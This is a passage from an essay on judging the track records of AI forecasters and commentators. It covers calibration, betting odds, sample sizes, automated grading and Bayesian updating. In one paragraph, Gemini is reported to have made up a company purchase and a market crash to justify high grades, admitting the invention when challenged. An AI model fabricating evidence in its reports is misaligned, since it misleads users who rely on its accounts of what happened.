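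The figure also averages errors that point in opposite directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The graders combined these into a single score of 80%, as one of them explained on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman's newsletter. The revenue gap has since widened. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, about 70% more. That difference is more useful to an investor than any average that includes it.

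Some of the grades depend on what the authors now think they should have said. METR's stricter time horizon, which requires success 80% of the time, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model. But the graph that readers saw in 2025 contained an error and showed faster growth, and METR's measure was growing at only 0.66 times that pace.

The worst grade was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027 came out before a METR study in which AI slowed programmers down, and in light of that study AI Futures Project now thinks its uplift estimate for early 2025 was too high. The bad grade therefore reflects an error about the starting point more than about the rate of progress. To use invented numbers, if AI 2027 had put uplift at 10% and predicted a rise to 30%, but uplift actually rose from 0% to 12%, it would have grown by 12 of the expected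 20 points, or 60% of the predicted pace. Measured from the mistaken 10%, it would have grown by only two points, or 10% of the predicted pace.

Other mistakes in the scenario can't be measured as a pace of progress. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the leading American company is ahead by two months at most. They say most of their qualitative predictions are on pace, though they admit that some described things that were already true when the scenario came out.

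The authors gave all these grades themselves, and they also estimated some of the facts behind them. For example, they estimated the current level of uplift and guessed that no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, while describing their uncertainty as extremely wide. They don't seem to have graded generously, since they chose the lower average, reported their own graphing error and let an unwelcome result on uplift stand. But an outsider would have to redo the estimates as well as the grading to check the 65%.

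The survey for 2025 is an independent check on some of the same people, because the same rules applied to everyone. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 on the leaderboard, and eighth of the 138 who answered before o3 was announced. His co-author Thomas Larsen came 16th, and Jonas Vollmer, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, came tenth. These are very good results, but the AI Futures Project gave ranks only for staff who had agreed to be named, and anyone who expected to do badly could have stayed anonymous. All three did worst on questions where they had overestimated the pace of progress.

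In 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, describing the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised it as almost entirely right. The post's author helped write AI 2027, so he was not a neutral judge, but he listed some of the errors. AI-generated propaganda did not rise as predicted. American limits on chip exports to China and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, well before the dates in the scenario. A separate evaluation, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, scores each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The difficulty score keeps obvious claims from earning full credit.

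### Journalists who publish probabilities

Since 2020 or so, the staff of Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, have put a probability on each of their predictions for the year. Vox's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if its probability was on the right side of 50%, and reports 19 correct, four incorrect and two undecided.

This rule throws away most of the information in the probabilities. It even marks a perfectly calibrated forecaster wrong each time one of her 30% events happens. The published list contains enough to do better. Sorting the 23 settled predictions by the probability that Vox gave shows how well calibrated they were:

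| Stated probability | Predictions | Number that should happen | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 40% | 11 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 55% to 90% | 12 | 8.2 | 9 |

The Brier score is 0.15, far better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. If anything, the staff were too cautious, since their probabilities implied 16 or 17 correct calls and they made 19, but that difference could easily be chance. They also judged themselves strictly in one doubtful case. They had given a 30% chance that a sports star would be suspended in a gambling scandal, and they counted a baseball player's paid leave as a suspension even though this made their call wrong.

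Only one of the 25 predictions was about AI. Vox gave a 30% chance that a major lab would formally claim to have achieved AGI in 2025, and none did. The list is good evidence that journalists can state sensible probabilities about politics, health and sport, but it provides almost no evidence of how they would do on AI.

Matthew Yglesias, a political columnist, made 50 predictions for 2025 and gave each one an 80% chance. In *What I got wrong in 2025* (Yglesias, 2026), he reports that 34 or 35 came true (68% or 70%), depending on a disputed case. If his true rate had been 80%, he would have done this badly only 3% to 6% of the time, so he was probably overconfident. Most of the shortfall came from foreign elections, where four of his ten predictions came true. Of the other 40, 75% to 78% came true, almost as many as he had claimed.

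His Brier score was 0.22 or 0.23, only a little better than always saying 50%. Because he gave every prediction 80%, he also couldn't show that he could tell his safer predictions from his riskier ones. If he had suspected that he knew less about foreign elections and given those ten predictions 50%, his score would have improved to about 0.19. Marcus's labels of high, medium and low confidence show readers which predictions he considers safer, but without numbers nobody can check whether he was overconfident.

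The closest equivalent for AI is Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), by the journalists Timothy B. Lee and Kai Williams and eight guests. They state a confidence for each prediction, 74% on average, so they should get 12 or 13 right if they are well calibrated. It's too early to score the list, but early evidence is available for some predictions. Lee gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach their revenue goals for the year, $30 billion and $15 billion respectively. At the July rate Todd reported, the two companies would together take in over $40 billion between August and December, though the prediction requires each to meet its own goal.

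Some of the predictions are specified much more clearly than others. Lee gave a 90% probability that the American economy would grow by less than 3.5% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, a period he chose because later figures would come out too late for a year-end review. He offered this as a test of AI 2027, since an approaching takeoff ought to show up in economic growth. As a base rate, he noted that annual growth hadn't passed 3.5% in a decade, apart from the recovery from Covid. A guest gave the same probability that major AI companies would "stop investing" in MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. A probability doesn't help much there, because people could disagree about when a company has stopped investing in a standard.

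The last two entries are deliberately contradictory. Williams gave a 70% chance that Meta's video app, Vibes, would have more users than OpenAI's Sora in a year, and Lee gave a 65% chance that Sora would have more. Barring a tie, the pair will add exactly one success to the list whichever app has more users, so it is better to score the two men separately.

Stated probabilities can also show that commentators agree more than their prose suggests. Understanding AI doesn't expect a fast takeoff, while Cotra thinks one is possible this year. Yet Williams gave a 55% chance that a model would manage 20-hour software tasks in 2026, and Cotra's range for the same METR measure implies roughly 60%. They disagree much more about what such a model would lead to than about whether it is coming. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) calls a crash in AI "highly likely" if not guaranteed,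 but it gives no probability to compare with other forecasts, and "crash" could mean anything from a month of falling share prices to a wave of bankruptcies.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage say that four are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four would stretch the most capable people:

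- Follow a new film, including the plot twists and the jokes; answer searching questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the *New York Times*; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a non-expert's instructions.
- With little or no human help, write Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

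Brundage can still win if AI fails two of the ten tasks. Even if AI manages all seven of the others, it must also manage at least one of the three that name a prize.

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. To turn these odds into a probability, let p be the chance that Brundage wins. He gains $2,000 with probability p and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − p, so he breaks even when

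2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

which gives p = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. In general, the break-even probability is the amount you risk divided by the total at stake. Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. Marcus risks $2,000 to win $20,000, so he needs only a 9% chance of being right. He might believe he has a 10% chance or a 99% chance, and would accept the same terms either way. He and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

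Even the 91% for Brundage is less firm than it seems, because both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins. If Brundage lost, he would give up only the choice of where his $20,000 goes. If he thought Marcus's charity was nearly as good as his own, he could accept these odds with much less confidence that he would win.

Other forecasters thought Brundage had made a bad bet. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,000, and a fair stake against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $400. Metaculus forecasters weren't dismissive of AI in general, and on a related question gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

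The bet is still open, and there is no official tally. In early 2026, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". Since then, Brundage's position has improved most in mathematics. Cotra's dozen or more machine-checked results are relevant to the task about proofs, and Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September, though nobody has formally validated the result. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether it counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Books and screenplays seem further off. Even Cotra, who is far from a sceptic, described AI agents' writing as poor in August. In games, Fable took about 50 hours to finish a Pokémon game, and agents playing Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty but none of 21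 at a harder one.

Having an opponent has improved the wording of the bet, because neither man can quietly redefine a task once he sees how things are going. After a mathematician objected to the task about proofs, they narrowed it to 20 papers whose background results are already in a computer library, and required success on all 20. They left the meaning of "Oscar-calibre" to a panel of judges, whom both men must accept and who may take months to decide. However, a precise definition can make a bet less informative. The programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, which he defined as a program that proves theorems as well as he does, by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the claim false, but even if he had won, few people would have agreed that AGI had arrived.

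A bet also produces only one result, however many tasks it covers. If AI manages seven of the ten, Marcus wins, just as he would if it managed none. The result can still be informative when two views are as far apart as these. Brundage would be about five times as likely to win if his 91% was right as if the Metaculus forecast was right, and about nine times as likely to lose if the Metaculus forecast was right as if his own was. Neither result would show who is the better forecaster in general, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes many bets at 91% loses about one in eleven.

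## Commentary and forecasts set against the same outcomes

The fairest way to compare commentators with forecasters would be to ask both groups the same questions about AI, with the same deadlines, and score their answers. Nobody seems to have published such a study, though a few projects have done part of it.

Metaculus' *[Updated] Public Figure Predictions* comes closest to comparing commentary and forecasts on the same outcomes. This experimental feature collected testable claims by public figures and linked them to the site's own questions. Ideally, the linked question would resolve by exactly the criteria in the claim. Metaculus' *Elon Musk* page has 31 questions, and Marcus wrote at the start of 2025 that the site was preparing a page for him. Metaculus doesn't seem to have published overall scores for the public figures and its own forecasters. To calculate Brier scores for the public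 figures, it would first have to assign probabilities to claims that were made without them.

From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores and made his own, so his numbers can be compared with theirs. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, his predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. This suggests that an informed individual can forecast AI progress about as well as a crowd. However, Steinhardt ran the experiment himself, and he was making forecasts rather than writing commentary.

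In the AI Digest survey for 2025, some people who write about AI also answered the same questions as everyone else. Epoch AI names Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, who came 14th. However, both had volunteered to be scored.

### A small comparison for the end of 2025

The survey provides fixed questions with known answers, which we can compare with what commentators were saying between November 2024 and January 2025. The optimists are Kevin Weil and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the more cautious commentators are Marcus and Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Tao had reviewed part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original problems written by experts (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

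| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Optimistic claim | Cautious claim | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | | Tao: "in the near term", solving the problems would basically take an expert, or a semi-expert helped by AI and other software | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | | | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Weil: ChatGPT would do things for people, such as filling out online forms and booking restaurants | Marcus: agents would be far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | 60% | 72.6% |
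| Cybench (hacking competitions) | | | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | | Marcus: profits from AI models would stay modest or nonexistent | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the biggest problem | | | 2% | About 0.6% |

An empty cell means no checkable claim by these four people turned up. Other people may have made one. For example, Anthropic's leaders may well have predicted a SWE-bench Verified score, since the company often puts that benchmark first when it announces a model. Altman's remark that agents "may" join the workforce doesn't fit any row. Only four of the twelve commentary cells are filled, and none of the four claims includes a number.

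Later results don't clearly show that Tao's comment, quoted in Creative Collaboration's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024), was too cautious. About 14 months after the comment, AI was solving 40.7% of the problems without an expert or a graduate student. But Epoch AI describes roughly a quarter of the problems as undergraduate level, half as graduate level and a quarter as research level, and notes that a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. An AI could therefore reach that score without solving any of the hardest problems, which may be the ones Tao had in mind. He also gave no date for "near term", so even knowing which problems he saw might not settle whether he was too cautious.

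The OSWorld result supports both Weil's and Marcus's claims about agents, even though the two seem to contradict each other. A model that succeeds 72.6% of the time at tasks such as duplicating slides can do things on a computer for you, but it also fails more than a quarter of the time. If an errand took five such steps, each with an independent 72.6% chance of success, the model would finish it only about 20% of the time. The survey's median was about 13 points too low on this question, but we can't calculate a similar error for either man.

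Marcus avoided the survey's large mistake on revenue by predicting "modest profits" instead. This was a safe prediction, since AI companies can multiply their revenue and still lose money, and he had pointed out that OpenAI didn't expect a profit until at least 2029. But a reader who took it to mean that few people would pay for AI would have been badly misled. His post recommended the AI Digest survey and mentioned its questions on benchmarks and revenue, but gave no figures of its own for either.

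Commentators who gave numbers could be wrong by a lot. Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey admits that they wrote in May 2025 that the FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and that they thought even 75% was reasonable. The reviewer blames this partly on overreacting to OpenAI's o3 model, as many survey respondents had.

Systematic forecasts aren't always reliable either. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* included some of the same questions, and in February 2025 its forecast for FrontierMath was 14%, even though OpenAI had already claimed 24% for o3. This "community" forecast combined the guesses of only five people.

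### Why collected claims overshoot and panels undershoot

Most of the failed predictions in Jessica Taylor's collection overestimated AI, whereas the expert and superforecaster panels of 2022 underestimated it. The two sets of predictions come from different people and are about different things, so this contrast doesn't establish that commentators are too excited and forecasters too cautious.

Taylor warned that bold claims are more likely to be quoted, and her list for later years shows this selection effect. *2025 in AI predictions* includes 16 predictions under 2026. Even on a generous count, only about four are cautious, including Marcus's on household robots and one that AGI was at least 18 months away. Several people listed under 2035 and later, such as Andrej Karpathy and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, expect AGI to take a decade or more. Their views correctly implied that there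 would be no AGI in 2025, but nobody entered this as a prediction for that year. Adding ten such entries to Taylor's 12 verdicts would raise the share marked correct from one in 12 to 11 in 22, even though nobody's foresight would have changed.

The wording of a claim also limits how it can be wrong. A claim that AGI will arrive in 2025 can only be too optimistic, whereas a numerical forecast, such as 60% on OSWorld, can be too high or too low. A collection full of claims like "AGI by next year" will therefore overestimate progress whenever it is wrong.

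People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially on how much we can learn about AGI from benchmark progress. In an interview with Epoch AI, Tao said that current systems are very bad at learning from a failed approach. Benchmark scores can't easily settle that criticism, because they could rise while it remained true.

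The difference between questions isn't the whole explanation, because some individuals also overestimated benchmark scores. One of them expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best result Taylor found was about half that.

Panels may also rely too heavily on base rates. Superforecasters learn to ask how often similar events have happened, which works well for coups and elections but gives little warning of a technology that is improving unusually fast. The evidence from benchmarks is consistent with this explanation. In Steinhardt's experiment, scores on the MATH benchmark were in "the far right tail" of what experts and superforecasters had predicted. The following year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' predictions were also further below the results than experts'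 predictions were.

Base rates don't explain the 2025 survey's results as well. Its respondents followed AI closely and expected revenue to grow fast, but it grew even faster. On Cybench, some of those who explained their answers pointed to the difficulty of the tasks rather than extending the trend in scores. On public concern, respondents would have done better if they had relied more on the base rate.

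The best check on the supposed clash is the survey results of people who also write about AI. Cotra's forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue. She pointed out that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. Kokotajlo and two colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect very fast progress, yet they did particularly well both on public concern, where the median forecast was too high, and on Cybench, where it was too low.

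There is little evidence that commentators generally overshoot and forecasters generally undershoot. Selection probably explains much of the overshooting in collections of public claims, and excessive caution about trends explains much of the undershooting by superforecasters on benchmarks. We can't say how much each contributes, because nobody has a complete count of commentators' predictions.

### How many predictions a comparison needs

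Even a perfectly fair comparison would need a lot of predictions. The State of AI Report has one of the longer graded records in AI commentary, with 33 hits in 69 predictions, or 47.8%. If we treat these as a sample of the predictions its authors might have made, the usual 95% interval for their hit rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.478 ± 1.96 × √(0.478 × 0.522/69) = 0.478 ± 0.118

That is roughly 36% to 60%. After eight years of predictions, we can't tell whether the authors are right more often than wrong. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes that the predictions are independent and every verdict is correct.

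Comparing two sources is harder, since both hit rates are uncertain. The number of predictions needed from each source is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true hit rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference when there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For hit rates of 45% and 55%, n is 7.84 × 0.495/0.01, or about 390. Larger gaps need fewer predictions:

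| True hit rates | Predictions needed from each source |
|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | About 390 |
| 40% and 60% | About 95 |
| 35% and 65% | About 40 |
| 30% and 70% | About 21 |

The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year, so it would need 39 years to reach 390. Marcus made 25 for 2025 and would need nearly 16 years at that rate. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger of AI forecasts, tracks 22 predictions by the researcher Carl Shulman, 22 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and 12 by Cotra. With 22 predictions each, only a gap as large as 30% against 70% would be likely to be detectable. Most columnists will never make enough checkable predictions to reveal a ten-point gap, and any who did would take so long that both they and AI might have changed a great deal.

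A bigger sample also doesn't help if one source makes easier predictions. Having both sources answer the same questions would solve this problem and reduce the number of questions needed. We can learn which source is better only from questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a commentator and a panel disagree on 20% of questions, and the panel is right in three quarters of those cases. The panel's hit rate will be ten points higher, and about 155 shared questions would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 390 separate predictions from each. But 155 is still more than five times the number of predictions Marcus made for 2025.

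Stated probabilities show who was overconfident, but they don't remove the need for large samples. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that each question reveals only whether an event happened, not what its probability was. Suppose some events happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 70% will have a Brier score only 0.01 better, on average, than one who always says 60%. Scores on individual questions vary so much that it would take about 660 questions to detect this difference with the same 80% chance.

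### Scoring commentary automatically

Software could make collecting and grading hundreds of predictions much less work. A typical pipeline transcribes a podcast or reads an article, identifies the speaker, finds the predictions, and rewrites each one as a short claim. A language model then searches the web for what happened and grades each claim.

The idea predates modern language models. *TwitterPaul* (2012) extracted predictions about the 64 games of the football World Cup from tweets, using grammar rules to find someone holding an opinion, a word of prediction and a result. It also had to separate users' own predictions from those they were passing on. AI commentary poses the same problem, since much of it repeats what company leaders have said.

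Schnurr (2025) built a pipeline to collect and check predictions from *All-In*, a podcast whose four hosts often discuss technology and investment. For each prediction, it saved the exact quotation, a summary, the topics and a verdict with sources. Most hosts were right not much more than half the time. David Sacks did best of the four on AI. The overall hit rate was far higher than in Taylor's collection of striking claims. This is consistent with selection lowering her rate, but the people and subjects were also different. In at least one case, a host was only repeating a prediction by Musk, about xAI's Grok models.

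Schnurr had two language models, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4.1, grade the predictions, and they agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong verdicts. This is good agreement, since two graders who each marked half the predictions right at random would agree 50% of the time. But both models could rely on the same mistaken article, so the 89% doesn't measure their accuracy. When they disagreed, Grok was more likely to mark a prediction wrong, so a host's score depends partly on which model does the grading.

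*Automating Arb's Big Three Report* compared a model with human readers instead. Spicer, who wrote it, works at Sage, which ran the 2025 survey. Some years earlier, the research firm Arb had spent about eight person-weeks scoring the predictions of three science-fiction writers. Spicer gave a model a newspaper article by one of them, Isaac Asimov, in which Arb's readers had found 14 predictions. The model found ten of these and gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb's readers, so it matched them on both prediction and score in only half of the 14 cases.

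The number of predictions the software found also changed from one run to the next, which makes a hit rate hard to interpret. In the same article, OpenAI's GPT-4o found between six and 17, and its o1 model found between 12 and 17. Some of the variation comes from whether two related sentences are counted as one prediction or two, which people disagree about as well. Asimov's predictions were fairly explicit, and Spicer was unsure whether the method would work as well when predictions are only implied, as they often are in opinion columns.

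Bosse and colleagues report much lower error rates for questions with clear resolution criteria. Their system generated 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and AI agents decided the answers several months later. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four mistakes. From this, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions were annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

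The system achieved this partly by keeping only about 11% of the 14,073 questions it drafted, after checking them for ambiguity, quality and duplicates. It used the articles only as inspiration, so its questions were not the journalists' own predictions. Someone scoring a columnist can't replace an unclear claim with a better question and still call it her prediction. If the software drops her vague claims instead, the score will cover only her most precise ones.

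Several people have already used AI models to grade AI commentary. The analysis of Marcus's claims used two models to score 2,218 of them. In a smaller test, *AI predictions 2025 report card*, the media and AI newsletter writer Taylor-Watt asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to grade his 16 predictions for the year. One was that Microsoft or Amazon would acquire a major AI startup. ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10, and Claude and Taylor-Watt gave it 0. Gemini gave it 10, citing Microsoft's purchase of Synapse AI for $9.5 billion. When Taylor-Watt challenged this, Gemini replied that it had made up the purchase. It had also made up a market crash to support another high grade.

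Even the overall grades were unreliable. Taylor-Watt and Claude both gave 6.8 out of 10 overall, but his 16 individual grades average 6.1 and Claude's average 6.4. He published his grades next to the chatbots', so their grades may have influenced his.

None of these projects seems to have asked forecasters the same questions, or to have used human judges who hadn't seen its software's verdicts to measure how often the software misreads AI commentary. More work may follow. One reader of Taylor's collection proposed gathering predictions from about a hundred AI influencers and checking them automatically. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a request for suggestions linked to Spicer's work, drew interest in a podcast interview with Aschenbrenner.

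Grading errors also increase the number of predictions needed. If a grader reverses 5% of verdicts at random, a true gap of ten points between two sources shrinks to nine, and the number of predictions needed from each rises from 390 to about 480. At 11%, about 640 are needed. Errors that consistently favour one side are worse, because collecting more predictions won't remove them. If Gemini was searching for events that would make the prediction come true, as its explanation suggests, its invented purchase was an error of this kind.

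Automated grading would still save a lot of work. The expert who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking 390 would take about 85 hours. But grading faster doesn't increase the number of predictions to grade when a columnist makes only a handful of checkable claims a year.

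## How to turn a commentator's claim into a probability

Most commentators will never make enough checkable predictions to show how reliable they are, so readers have to judge their claims one at a time. They can turn a claim into a probability with Bayes' theorem, which Tetlock used to work out how far his experts should have changed their minds. Readers start with the probability they would have given the event before seeing the claim, then adjust it according to how much more likely the commentator would be to make the claim if the event were going to happen than if it weren't.

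### The procedure

1. Restate the claim as a yes-or-no question with a threshold and a deadline.
2. Set a starting probability from a base rate or a trend, as if you had never seen the claim.
3. Ask how much likelier this source would be to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio.
4. Convert the starting probability into odds, multiply the odds by the ratio, and convert the result back into a probability.
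5. Compare your answer with a published forecast, if there is one.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

### A reporter and an opinion writer

Suppose a reporter writes on the first of the month that an AI company is about to launch its next model. A forecaster could restate this claim as a question about whether paying customers will be able to use the model by the last day of the month. Suppose also that the company has released seven major models in the past 35 months, so the starting probability is 20%.

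The reporter has sources inside the company. In months when a release is coming, she has a 60% chance of hearing about it and publishing a story like this one. In months when no release is coming, she still has a 15% chance of publishing one, because a source is mistaken or the company changes its plans. Her ratio is 60/15, or 4, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%.

An opinion writer makes the same prediction because the company's rivals have all released something lately. He has no sources and is usually excited about AI. He would write this in 65% of months with a release and 50% of months without one, so his ratio is 1.3. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.325, a probability of about 25%.

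The same calculation is easier to follow if we imagine 100 such months, 20 of them with a release:

| Claim | Months with the claim and a release | Months with the claim but no release | Probability of a release after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's story | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Opinion writer's prediction | 13 | 40 | About 25% |

The opinion writer predicts slightly more of the releases than the reporter, but he also predicts 40 that don't happen.

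The starting probability matters as much as the source. The reporter's ratio of 4 would raise a probability of 5% to only 17%, but would raise one of 50% to 80%.

### Estimating the ratio

The ratio is the hardest number to choose. It helps to ask whether the writer would have made the same claim if it were false. Someone who predicts a release every month has a ratio of 1, so the prediction should not change your estimate, even in the months when it comes true. If the same enthusiast writes that the release has been delayed, that is stronger evidence, because he would seldom say so without a reason. Company leaders have inside knowledge, which raises their ratio, but they also have a reason to promise a product that isn't ready, which lowers it.

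If a type of source has a track record, you can estimate its ratio by dividing the odds after its claims by the odds before them. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura (2015) collected 501 merger rumours that newspapers published between 2000 and 2011. Within a year, 33% of the rumours were followed by a public bid for the target company. Assuming that 5% of similar companies receive a bid in any year, a rumour raised the odds from about 0.053 to about 0.5, a ratio of about 9.5. If the base rate is 10%, the ratio is about 4.5. So a rumour was strong evidence of a bid, even though two thirds of the rumours didn't come true within a year.

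The probability also depends on the deadline and the level of detail. Only 15.8% of the rumours led to a bid within a month, and only 8.4% both did so and named the right bidder. A reader who restates a report with a tighter deadline than the reporter's should therefore lower the probability.

Merger rumours were more likely to come true if the article mentioned a price, discussed possible bidders or said that talks were advanced, and less likely if it used a lot of words like "maybe" and "appears". Reporters who specialised in the company's industry were more accurate. Rumours about large, well-known companies were less accurate, probably because newspapers will print a weaker story if more people want to read it. The leading AI companies also attract a lot of attention, so the same caution probably applies to stories about them. Mergers differ from model releases, so these findings are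 a better guide to which reports deserve a higher ratio than to its exact size.

### Five articles with one source

By the end of the day, four more websites have repeated the reporter's story. If you treated the five articles as separate evidence, you would multiply the starting odds by 4 five times, giving odds of 256 and a probability of 99.6%. But if the other four websites would have repeated the story whether or not it was true, each of their articles has a ratio of 1, and the probability is still 50%.

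The ratio for each new article is how much more likely it is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, given the articles you have already read. If a second reporter with the same record had found the story through entirely separate sources, the probability would rise to 80%. If she had only called one of the first reporter's sources to check, her ratio might be 1.5, and the probability would rise only to 60%. Ahern and Sosyura's 501 rumours produced 2,142 articles, an average of more than four each, so a reader who counted articles would often have counted the same rumour several times.

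People can give repeated claims almost as much weight as independent ones, even when they notice that the source is the same. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 Americans invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one positive article and one negative one. The other two groups read four positive articles and one negative one. The positive articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other. Compared with the first group, confidence that the economy would improve was 15 points higher on a 100-point scale with four experts and 13 points higher with one. Most participants could later identify the experts they had read about, so they hadn't just overlooked the repetition.

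The participants may have assumed that four journalists wouldn't all rely on a bad expert, which would be a sensible reason to give repetition some weight. To test this, the researchers replaced the journalists with students writing essays, who couldn't have checked anything. The increases were 12 points when the students used different sources and 11 when they shared one.

Later studies are more mixed. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence by similar amounts whether they cited one expert or several. After that, posts citing the same expert added nothing, while posts citing new experts kept raising confidence. So people do eventually discount repetition, but a reader who sees only four or five articles about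 a model release may not have reached that point.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured the error using a task that had a correct answer. Participants were paid to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container, using estimates from four equally reliable computers. One group saw all four estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, whose average is 7.75. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and then its average with each of the others: 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both sets contain the same information, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number can work out that the other number is 9. But someone who averages the second group's four numbers gets 9.88, because the first computer's 12 is included in all of them.

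The researchers placed each answer on a scale where 0 means no double counting and 1 means treating all four messages as independent. The median was 0.68 for the 47 people who saw the mixed messages and 0.05 for the 47 who saw the separate estimates. Doubling the stakes hardly changed this. The error disappeared when there were only two messages, and most people avoided it when they worked with both versions of the task and could compare them. They could do the arithmetic but hadn't realised they needed to. It is therefore worth following the links in an AI news article back to the original report before counting the article as separate evidence.

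### Whether confidence deserves trust

Confident advisers have more influence when nobody can check their advice. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant made a guess, received advice from a fictional adviser and could then revise the guess. Some advisers were about 95% sure of their advice and others about 30% sure. Some were always right and others always wrong, whatever their confidence.

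When participants never learned whether the advice was right, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's. Accuracy made no difference. When participants were told for free whether the advice was right, accuracy mattered most. Confident advisers who were wrong then received the lowest credibility ratings, averaging 2.39, compared with 2.98 for hesitant advisers who were wrong and more than 4 for those who were right.

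A third group could find out how the adviser had done, but only by giving up a lottery ticket each time. This group is the most like newspaper readers, who could look up a columnist's old predictions but would have to spend an evening doing it. Participants gave up a ticket only 22% of the time. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% checked at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Confident advisers again had more influence, 77% against 54%.

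Being seen to make errors seems to damage an adviser's reputation more than his influence. In an earlier experiment with 184 people, some advisers were wrong about five photographs in a row, and participants saw each error. On the next five photographs, participants still moved 54% of the way towards those advisers' estimates, compared with 84% for advisers who had been right. They had some reason to, because the researchers had told them that the advisers had seen full-body pictures. Similarly, readers may keep listening to a company leader after his predictions have failed, because he knows things that they don't.

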